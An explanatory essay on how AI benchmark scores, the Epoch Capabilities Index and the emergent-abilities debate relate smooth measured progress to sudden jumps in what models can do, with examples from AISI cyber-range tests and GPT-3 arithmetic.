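# Smooth AI benchmark trends and sudden changes in what AI systems can accomplish

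## What does it mean for scores to rise smoothly while usefulness jumps?

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores often rise modestly from one model to the next, while the ability to finish a whole job can go from almost never to a good part of the time. One simulated cyber-attack shows both patterns. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range, a mock computer network on which an attack can run safely. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed 22. No earlier model had finished the attack, but Mythos Preview did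 so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even so, the tool had started to work for anyone who wanted to take over the network, while the average showed only a respectable improvement.

### Four quantities

Much of the confusion about whether AI progress is smooth comes from running four quantities together.

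- **Underlying ability** is whatever makes a model good or bad at tasks in general. Nobody observes it directly, so statisticians infer it from results.
- **The benchmark score** is what comes out when somebody runs the model on particular tasks and applies a particular metric, the rule that turns its outputs into a number.
- **Success at a whole task** is the probability that the model gets to the end of a job with every necessary step in place.
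- **The effect in the world** is what changes because people use the model: work finished, money saved, networks broken into.

In AISI's test, the average of 22 steps is a score and the 3 in 10 is success at a whole task, but neither measures real-world effects. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, give more general reasons for the gap between test results and real-world effects: real problems are more varied than test questions, developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over, and people need time to fit AI into their work.

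These quantities need not rise in proportion to one another. Ability can grow steadily while a score stays at zero, then climbs steeply, then flattens near the top. A model's score may rise without improving its success on whole tasks until it can overcome the last obstacle. Even when a model learns to finish a task, nobody may need that task done.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates ability

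Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates each model's underlying ability with a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index addresses a limitation of individual benchmarks, each of which can only distinguish between models in a middle range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, two strong models would both score close to 100% on an easy test. The paper combines many benchmarks into one scale, linking them through models that have been tested on several of them.

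The statistical model has three unknowns: the ability of each model (C), the difficulty of each benchmark (D) and the slope of each benchmark (α). It relates them to scores through an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the observed scores together. The fit does not use release dates or training compute (the amount of calculation that went into a model), so if the ECI rises in a straight line over time, the method did not produce that trend. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current data cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and corrects for benchmarks with a known share of faulty questions.

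The slope alone can make progress look sudden. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. The last row of the table converts Epoch's figures into time, using Epoch AI's calculation that the best models have advanced 14 points a year since September 2024.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
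|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | about 30 months | about 11 months |

The same steady growth in ability looks like a slow grind on WeirdML and like a breakthrough, all within a year, on ARC-AGI.

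### Why the units of a score are partly arbitrary

Some of the arbitrariness in the ECI is harmless. The fit stays the same if you add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by a positive constant and divide the slopes by it. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, this choice doesn't affect whether a trend is a straight line.

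The spacing of the scale is more of a problem. Epoch AI's *FAQ* cautions that a straight line in ECI need not be straight in anything else that people care about. It gives the example that, when Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the time horizon measurements. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year is nearly three doublings, so a straight line in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in task length, by a factor of about seven each year.

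How far apart two models score on a benchmark depends on which tasks the designer included. Suppose a designer writes ten tasks at each of ten difficulty levels. A model that could manage level 4 and can now manage level 5 gains 10 points out of 100. If a second designer writes 55 tasks at level 5 and five at each of the other levels, the same advance is worth 55 points. The second benchmark gives more weight to level 5 and less to every other level, but a reader who sees only the total score can't tell that.

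The ECI partly corrects for this by giving a steep slope to a benchmark whose tasks are similar in difficulty, so that a large rise in its score counts as a small gain in ability. But the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than results on individual questions, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. They also think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also cannot show uneven skills. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A model could therefore improve suddenly in one skill, such as breaking into networks, while its ECI score barely changed.

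### Smooth, fast and discontinuous

Progress is smooth when the next point on a graph can be predicted well from the earlier ones. It is fast when the line is steep. It is discontinuous when a single advance lands far above the earlier trend. Whether progress fits each of these descriptions depends on what the horizontal axis measures.

Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same recipe, so each doubling of compute adds about the same amount. Over time, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If ability is plotted by successive releases instead, the shape of the trend depends on when developers choose to release models, and a company that skips a release will seem to jump.

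In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos Preview, since the model costs about five times more to use and may be about five times larger. If training compute also grew fivefold, Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies a gain of 0.27 units, or about six months of ordinary progress. They based that estimate on three families of Llama models, which give a range of four to seven months. Mythos Preview would then be a jump from the previous release and ahead of the trend over time, but still roughly on the trend for training compute.

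A fast change need not be discontinuous. Ho and colleagues found a bend in the trend in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.352 units to 0.689. A series of ordinary-sized steps can produce such a change in rate. The bend itself is uncertain, because their detection method raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories that contained no acceleration. AI Impacts, a project that studies past technologies for clues to the future of AI, makes the same distinction in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* when it discusses AI systems that help build better AI systems. It says each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the result would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it could look much like one to people living through it.

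To size a real discontinuity, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses years of progress at the earlier rate:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate happened ahead of schedule. Suppose a measure had been growing by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. It gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts 10 to 100 years as moderate and 100 or more as large. Of the 38 historical trends it examined, 12 contained at least one large discontinuity that stood out clearly from the past trend. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so a third is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. The ratings of the best chess programs between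 1984 and 2018 contain no discontinuity of ten years or more.

"Months ahead of trend", now a common phrase for AI models, is the same measure over a shorter timescale, except that it usually compares a model with a line fitted to earlier models rather than with the last data point. At 14 ECI points a year, a month of progress is about 1.2 points, so a model 7 points above the line is six months early. On a version of the index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is two or three months ahead. The smaller lead may mean little, because the 90% interval around OpenAI's o3 on the general index is 3.2 points wide, or nearly three months of progress. Todd adds that one model ahead of trend may be a fluke or, in Anthropic's case, a sign of a company catching up after falling behind.

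Expressing a gap in time solves only the minor part of the units problem. The answer no longer depends on the scale's zero point or unit size, but it still depends on the shape of the assumed curve. For example, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of ten years or more in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, and none when it assumed a hyperbola.

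The measure also doesn't work for anything that starts at zero, because the earlier rate is zero and the discontinuity comes out infinite. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and mostly uninteresting, arguing that if the new thing were important, some broader measure with a longer history would jump too. Complete attacks on AISI's range are an awkward case for this argument. They are what an attacker wants, and they went from none to some while the broader measure, average steps, rose by six.

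AI Impacts considers the possibility that steady technical progress crosses a threshold in value, as when gradually improving boats can finally reach the next island. It responds with an economic argument. Suppose that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and the resulting guns would be far better but also far more expensive, so bullet speed would jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts calls this argument theoretical and offers nuclear weapons as its one supporting case. They were a leap of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per unit of weight, with no clear leap in cost-effectiveness. The argument assumes that whoever gains from the technology paid to develop it, so it doesn't apply to someone who steals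 it.

### Why the shape matters for security

A thief would steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The copy does not improve when the developer later trains better models, so its value depends on what the model could already do when it was stolen, plus any improvements the thief makes.

The date on which a thief steals a model's weights matters much more if usefulness jumps at a threshold than if it rises in step with a smooth score. With a smooth rise, a thief who struck three months too early would get a slightly worse tool. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test on a hardened network, with safeguards switched off and no human defenders. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.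 A thief who wanted a model to do that one job unattended would have found GPT-6 Astra's weights sufficient and GPT-5.6 Sol's almost useless.

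## Are sudden jumps in language models produced by the way they are scored?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which models appeared to do so. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that the scoring rules had produced the jumps. Both papers deal with models that are now long out of date, but the second paper's mathematics applies to any test.

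### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against training compute, an emergent ability appears as a flat line near random guessing, then a climb well above it.

Arithmetic is a well-known example of a sudden jump. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, includes one on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The prompt gives the model a couple of solved problems and then a new one. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the model's weights). Scores for Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, with the rise at 68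 billion.

Models had to be larger to add longer numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had already pointed out a jump in arithmetic performance between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest one, which has 175 billion parameters. The largest model got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones. Its accuracy fell to 25.5% with four digits and 9.3% with five, according to the results table in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

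A flat stretch in benchmark scores can mislead people, as happened with Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind as GPT-3, and it scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters, so greater scale had been enough.

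Wei and colleagues saw that scoring might explain part of the pattern. If a long answer earns credit only when every character is right, they wrote, the metric may disguise gradual improvement as emergence. So for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump, they examined a finer measure, the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. On all six, that probability had been improving among the smaller models while their scores stayed near zero or chance. They did not consider this a full explanation, because it didn't show why the scores jumped at particular model sizes or let anyone predict those sizes.

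### From one token to a whole answer

Schaeffer and colleagues built a small mathematical model of how scoring could produce sudden jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05.

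Researchers have found again and again that the loss falls smoothly as models grow, along a curve known as a power law. For a model with N parameters:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is a negative number that fixes how fast the loss falls. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability p that the model gets a single token right:

p = e^(−loss) = e^(−(N/c)^α)

This rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that a metric gives credit only for a perfect answer. If mistakes at different positions are independent, the model has to succeed L times in a row:

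exact match ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

A metric that counts mistakes behaves quite differently. Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of wrong tokens is:

expected errors ≈ L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give these results.

| Probability of a correct token (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Expected errors, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.00 |
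| 0.50 | 3% | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

The model improves considerably as p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but exact match barely changes. From 0.8 to 0.95, the increase in p is half as large, but exact match rises by 44 points. The slope of p^5 is 5p^4, so an extra percentage point on p adds about 0.3 points of exact match when p is 0.5 and about 4 points when p is 0.95. At any value of p, the extra point reduces the expected number of errors by 0.05.

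A longer answer also delays the rise. If the loss halves with every fourfold increase in size (α = −0.5), a model must be 25 times larger to get five tokens right as often as it now gets one, because its loss must be five times lower. On the logarithmic size axis that these graphs normally use, the formula's exact-match curve has the same shape as the single-token curve but is shifted to the right. The flat stretch appears because this shift brings the bottom of the curve into the range of sizes that people have tested.

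The formula is a sketch, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. They don't need the loss to follow exactly this power law, and they say outright that the assumptions of independence and a constant error rate are false. GPT-3's published results show how far off the constant rate can be. If the largest model got each digit right equally often in short and long sums, its 80.2% on three-digit addition would imply about 70% on five-digit addition, but it scored 9.3%. Each digit must also have been harder to get right in longer sums. This doesn't weaken the argument about scoring, which requires only that p improve smoothly as models grow, but it does mean that p^L can't be relied on for accurate forecasts from one task to another.

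### Scores with a cut-off

Exact-match scoring cannot explain every case that Wei and colleagues collected. Several of their tasks are multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer that a small error could make wrong. They gave this as a reason to think that a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer that multiple-choice scoring distorts progress in another way. Under the usual BIG-Bench rule, a model scores 1 if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 if it doesn't. On a question with two options, a series of models might give the correct one probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their scores would be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The score jumps between the third and fourth models, even though their probabilities differ by only 0.02, the smallest gap in the series.

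The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, has no such cut-off. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the correct option, so lower is better. The five models would score 0.36, 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20, with no jump.

Scoring each question with a cut-off makes the total score jump only if many of the questions are about equally difficult, as they are on benchmarks that the ECI gives a steep slope. Scoring therefore explains sudden jumps less well on broad tests, whose questions vary more in difficulty.

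### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

If the metric creates the jump, scoring the same answers differently should remove it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family, which was publicly available through OpenAI's API in sizes of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

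They first scored the answers by exact match. For answers of four or five digits, the familiar jump appeared, with little or no success among the smaller models and a steep rise at the largest. Then they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with size. Since the outputs had not changed, the difference can only have come from the metric.

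The formula also implies that each additional token in an answer should shrink the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor and increase edit distance by a roughly constant amount. The results approximately fitted both patterns.

There are only four models, though, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. With the illustrative α = −0.5, a 26-fold increase would raise p from 0.5 to 0.87 and exact match on five tokens from 3% to 51%. Neighbouring models on the graph would be 48 percentage points apart even if accuracy rose smoothly with size. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as a separate cause of apparent jumps.

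Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied to this and other objections in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He grants that a graph with enough model sizes might well look smooth, but he thinks the flat stretch would still be there and that extrapolating from it would still give the wrong answer. He also redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained.

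### How small tests turn low success rates into zeros

Where a benchmark curve is flat at zero, the models' true success rates may still be above zero. On a test of n questions, the lowest score above zero is 1/n, and a model with a true success rate well below that will usually score zero. If its true success rate is q, it will fail every question with probability (1 − q)^n.

If one model has p = 0.2 and a better one has p = 0.4, and both give answers of five tokens, the better model is 32 times more likely to produce a perfect answer, because doubling p multiplies p^5 by 2^5. But its success rate is still only 1%. On a test of 50 questions, it has a 60% chance of scoring zero and the weaker model has a 98% chance, so the two would usually both score zero and look equally incapable.

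A tester would need about 9,400 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer from the weaker model. Some tests in this debate were much smaller. Wei and colleagues note that one of their six BIG-Bench tasks, on logical arguments, has 32 questions, so a single answer moves the score by about three percentage points.

Test size is a separate problem from the choice of metric, but the two make each other worse. Exact match gives small models success rates close to zero, which a small test then records as zero. Counting token errors reduces this problem considerably, because it can show a model getting more tokens right even when it never gets a whole answer right.

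Testing on more data can therefore also remove a jump, without changing the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic problems and again scored the GPT-3 models by exact match. Every model, including the smallest, did better than chance on both tasks, and accuracy improved steadily when plotted on a logarithmic scale. They don't report how many problems they added.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a different remedy, called PassUntil. The tester runs the model on a question until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice, rather than fixing the number of attempts in advance. The number of attempts needed gives an estimate of the success rate, however small. Measuring low rates takes a lot of computing time, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 10,000 attempts for each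 success.

Researchers could in principle use measurements of this kind to predict a rise before it shows up on an ordinary test. Suppose that a model has p = 0.20, and that one four times larger has p = 0.45. Their exact-match rates on five tokens are 0.03% and about 2%. A short test could easily record both as zero, which would give no reason to expect a later rise. But the loss has halved, from 1.61 to 0.80. If it halves again with each of the next three fourfold increases in size, it will reach 0.10, where p is 0.90 and exact match is about 60%.

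Real tasks are harder to forecast than this example, in which the formula is true by assumption. In his blog post, Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the score that people care about. He had not seen substantial evidence that any smooth measure could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores.

### Which BIG-Bench metrics show jumps

The arithmetic experiment covers one family of models and two tasks. To find out whether metrics explain jumps more widely, Schaeffer and colleagues examined published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should appear under any sensible metric, whereas jumps caused by scoring should appear mainly under a few harsh ones.

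They needed a way to find jumps automatically, and took one from the researchers behind BIG-Bench. Its "emergence score" divides the total change in performance across a family of models by the typical change between neighbouring sizes:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbours)

The emergence score is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst result does. Five models that score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a typical change of 10 and an emergence score of 4. Five that score 0, 1, 0, 1 and 40 have the same range but a typical change of 1, so their emergence score is 40.

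At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. A high emergence score is only a hint, so Schaeffer and colleagues also used a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand. Those abilities appeared under only four of the metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under either exact string match or the multiple-choice rule.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Exact match and multiple choice are very common ways to score language tasks, and if most BIG-Bench results used them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and they take the absence of jumps under the other metrics as evidence for their view. But scoring the same outputs with two metrics gives much stronger evidence than counting how many jumps appear under each metric.

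"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could rescore LaMDA's outputs because BIG-Bench includes them. On selected tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. The same check was not possible for PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three other model families with reported jumps, because their developers kept the models private.

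Chance may also account for some of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate about 40 metrics per task and ten model families, which gives roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure of about a million seems to be a slip). Among so many graphs, a few will look like jumps through noise alone, particularly if the tests are short. A researcher who publishes the striking graphs without correcting for the number examined will overstate how often jumps occur.

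### Making image models jump

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden jumps in models that process images. If harsh metrics caused the jumps in language models, similar metrics should produce them in image models too. The researchers tested this on three types of neural network.

In one experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues trained autoencoders of increasing size on a standard set of small photographs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric that counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

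*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares sudden gains in language models to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each month of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays low for a long time and then rises sharply as the typical jump passes one metre.

The other two experiments used all-or-nothing scoring, like exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one kind of network to recognise handwritten digits and another to recognise handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but the rise became abrupt when they gave credit only for getting every image in a group right. With groups of ten, a network that is right on 80% of single images would succeed on 11% of groups, and one that is right on 98% would succeed on 82%.

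These experiments show that a metric can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Finding out whether this happened in a particular language task requires rescoring the task itself, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for GPT-3's arithmetic and some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks.

### What Schaeffer and colleagues did and did not conclude

Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim between versions of their paper. In the May 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". In both versions, they said they were not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

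In the published version, Schaeffer and colleagues also allow for other explanations. The power law itself may bend at certain model sizes, which would make some jumps real. Another possibility, which they call very interesting, is that models learn many separate small skills, and a task becomes possible once a model is large enough to have learned all the skills it requires. They accept that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric.

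Press coverage was bolder. The university institute Stanford HAI announced the preprint in an article titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which concluded that there was no need to worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support such a general claim. They covered arithmetic, some multiple-choice tasks and small image models, and they explained jumps after the fact. To forecast a dangerous ability, somebody would have to choose the right smooth measure beforehand and know how it translates into success at the task.

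Later work has also found jumps that remain under a different metric. For example, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token.

A jump under exact match can matter a great deal to someone using a model, even if it has a smooth cause. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The only useful answer is 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Edit distance has the same weakness, since it treats a wrong first digit and a wrong last digit as equally serious, although in a sum of money the first could be an error of thousands and the second an error of pennies. Windows on Theory makes a similar point about reasoning, in which one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. The user needs every step to be right, and the probability of that rises much more sharply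 than the probability of getting a single given step right.

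## Which jumps remain when a smooth measure is used?

The argument that sudden jumps are a mirage can mean three different things:

- The model itself changes gradually as developers scale it up.
- Researchers can predict the change before it happens.
- The change is gradual for the person using the model.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Water boils abruptly but at a predictable temperature, while a share price usually moves in small steps that are hard to predict. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic and supported the claim that the model changes gradually, at least on those tasks. Later studies have tested both this claim and the one about prediction, mostly by looking for jumps that remain under a smooth metric.

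### Plotting ability against loss

A small model trained on plenty of good text can outdo a much larger one, so size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted test results against pre-training loss, the loss averaged over the text a model learns from. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

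On eight of the tests, results improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. At a loss of 2.2, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 11%.

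Having too few questions can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU. Du and colleagues used 14,042, enough to distinguish a rise of even one percentage point above chance from noise.

They then applied two continuous metrics to the exams to check whether the scoring rule caused the tipping point in accuracy. The first metric, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, showed the same tipping point.

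The second was the Brier score, which had removed the jumps in some of LaMDA's results. Here it is the squared error summed over all four options, so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues point out that a model can improve its score without learning anything about the questions. A model that always gives option A a probability of 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Scores therefore show knowledge of the subject only when they fall below 0.75, which didn't happen until the loss passed the tipping point.

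Du and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects the LaMDA results. On their reading, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four rescored tasks, so the smooth improvement among the smaller ones was not real progress. Their reading depends on a guess that the 2023 paper divided its scores by the number of options.

The curve bends at the reported tipping point, a loss of 2.2, and accuracy climbs gradually as loss falls further. The results are therefore fairly consistent with the claim that models change gradually. They are less consistent with the claim that progress can be predicted, since a researcher whose best model had a loss of 2.5 would have found no sign of progress on MMLU under any of the three metrics.

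Once developers know that the threshold is a loss of 2.2, they can estimate how large a model must be to reach it, because loss falls in a regular way as they add parameters and data. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it. Other developers cannot simply reuse the figure, because loss also depends on the training text and on how they split it into tokens.

To fit these findings, Du and colleagues propose defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, which Wei and colleagues had used. Under the new definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Du and colleagues caution that there may be no further tipping points at larger scales.

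### Sudden changes during training

A graph of finished models has few points, so a jump is hard to tell from a gap in the data. Researchers can get many more points by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* applies a smooth measure to Pythia, a family of open models. It covers five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that start from different random weights. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has begun to repeat itself. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of the run, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, which were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The same happened on three other tasks, including one in which the model has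 to work out which person a sentence refers to.

Probability has no cut-off and doesn't require a run of correct tokens, so the 2023 critique doesn't explain these jumps. The researchers also found a change inside the model that coincided with the jumps. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. Before the jump on the repetition task, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some attended to the previous token and others to the number to be copied. The researchers recovered most of the gain by imposing the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint on the earlier one.

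These are very small skills, each tested mainly on a single prompt, but many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. The researchers trained a one-layer model on an artificial puzzle with 16 outputs, and its total loss fell in steps, one each time the model learned to predict another output. A large language model learns a vast number of things at different times, so its overall loss could fall smoothly even if it learned each of them abruptly. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show whether individual skills arrive gradually.

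In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) also claim to see a sudden reorganisation, in an even smaller model. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, five times over. The model wrote one character at a time. Partway through training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, although the loss showed no break.

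Hong and Hong regard this as evidence against the scoring explanation, because word length is a continuous measure. The argument is weak because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, which is exact-match scoring. Longer words would therefore appear late and fairly quickly even if the model's spelling improved gradually.

Model size only partly predicted when a Pythia model learned the repetition task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at quite different points in training. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

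*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the point at which induction heads form doesn't depend on the size of the model. Induction heads are model components that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The study leaves open whether other abilities follow the same pattern, but if they did, researchers could time a transition in a small, cheap model and expect it at the same point in a large one.

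### Averages that hide success and failure

Each training run starts from random weights and usually goes through its training text in random order. A number called the seed determines both. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 can affect the outcome as much as choosing new random values for all of them.

Most studies of scale train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 200 random seeds at each size for addition and 250 for a counting task. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers to see whether the models had learned a general method.

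At many model sizes, the runs had either learned to add the longer numbers or largely failed, with few in between. As the models grew, more of the runs succeeded, so the average rose fairly smoothly, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that a run scores 90% if it learns the skill and 0% if it doesn't.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
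|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The average shows no jump, yet no model scores near 54%. A developer who trained one model of each size would usually see the score jump from zero to 90%, but the size at which this happened would be largely luck. The first success would come at size 1 in 20% of cases, at size 2 in 32%, at size 3 in 29% and at size 4 in 15%. In the remaining 4%, every run would fail.

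Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. The groups remained when they rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure. They also found a real size threshold. With the width fixed, no model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers. Some highly successful runs appeared as soon as models had three layers, though most runs did not succeed until the models were considerably deeper.

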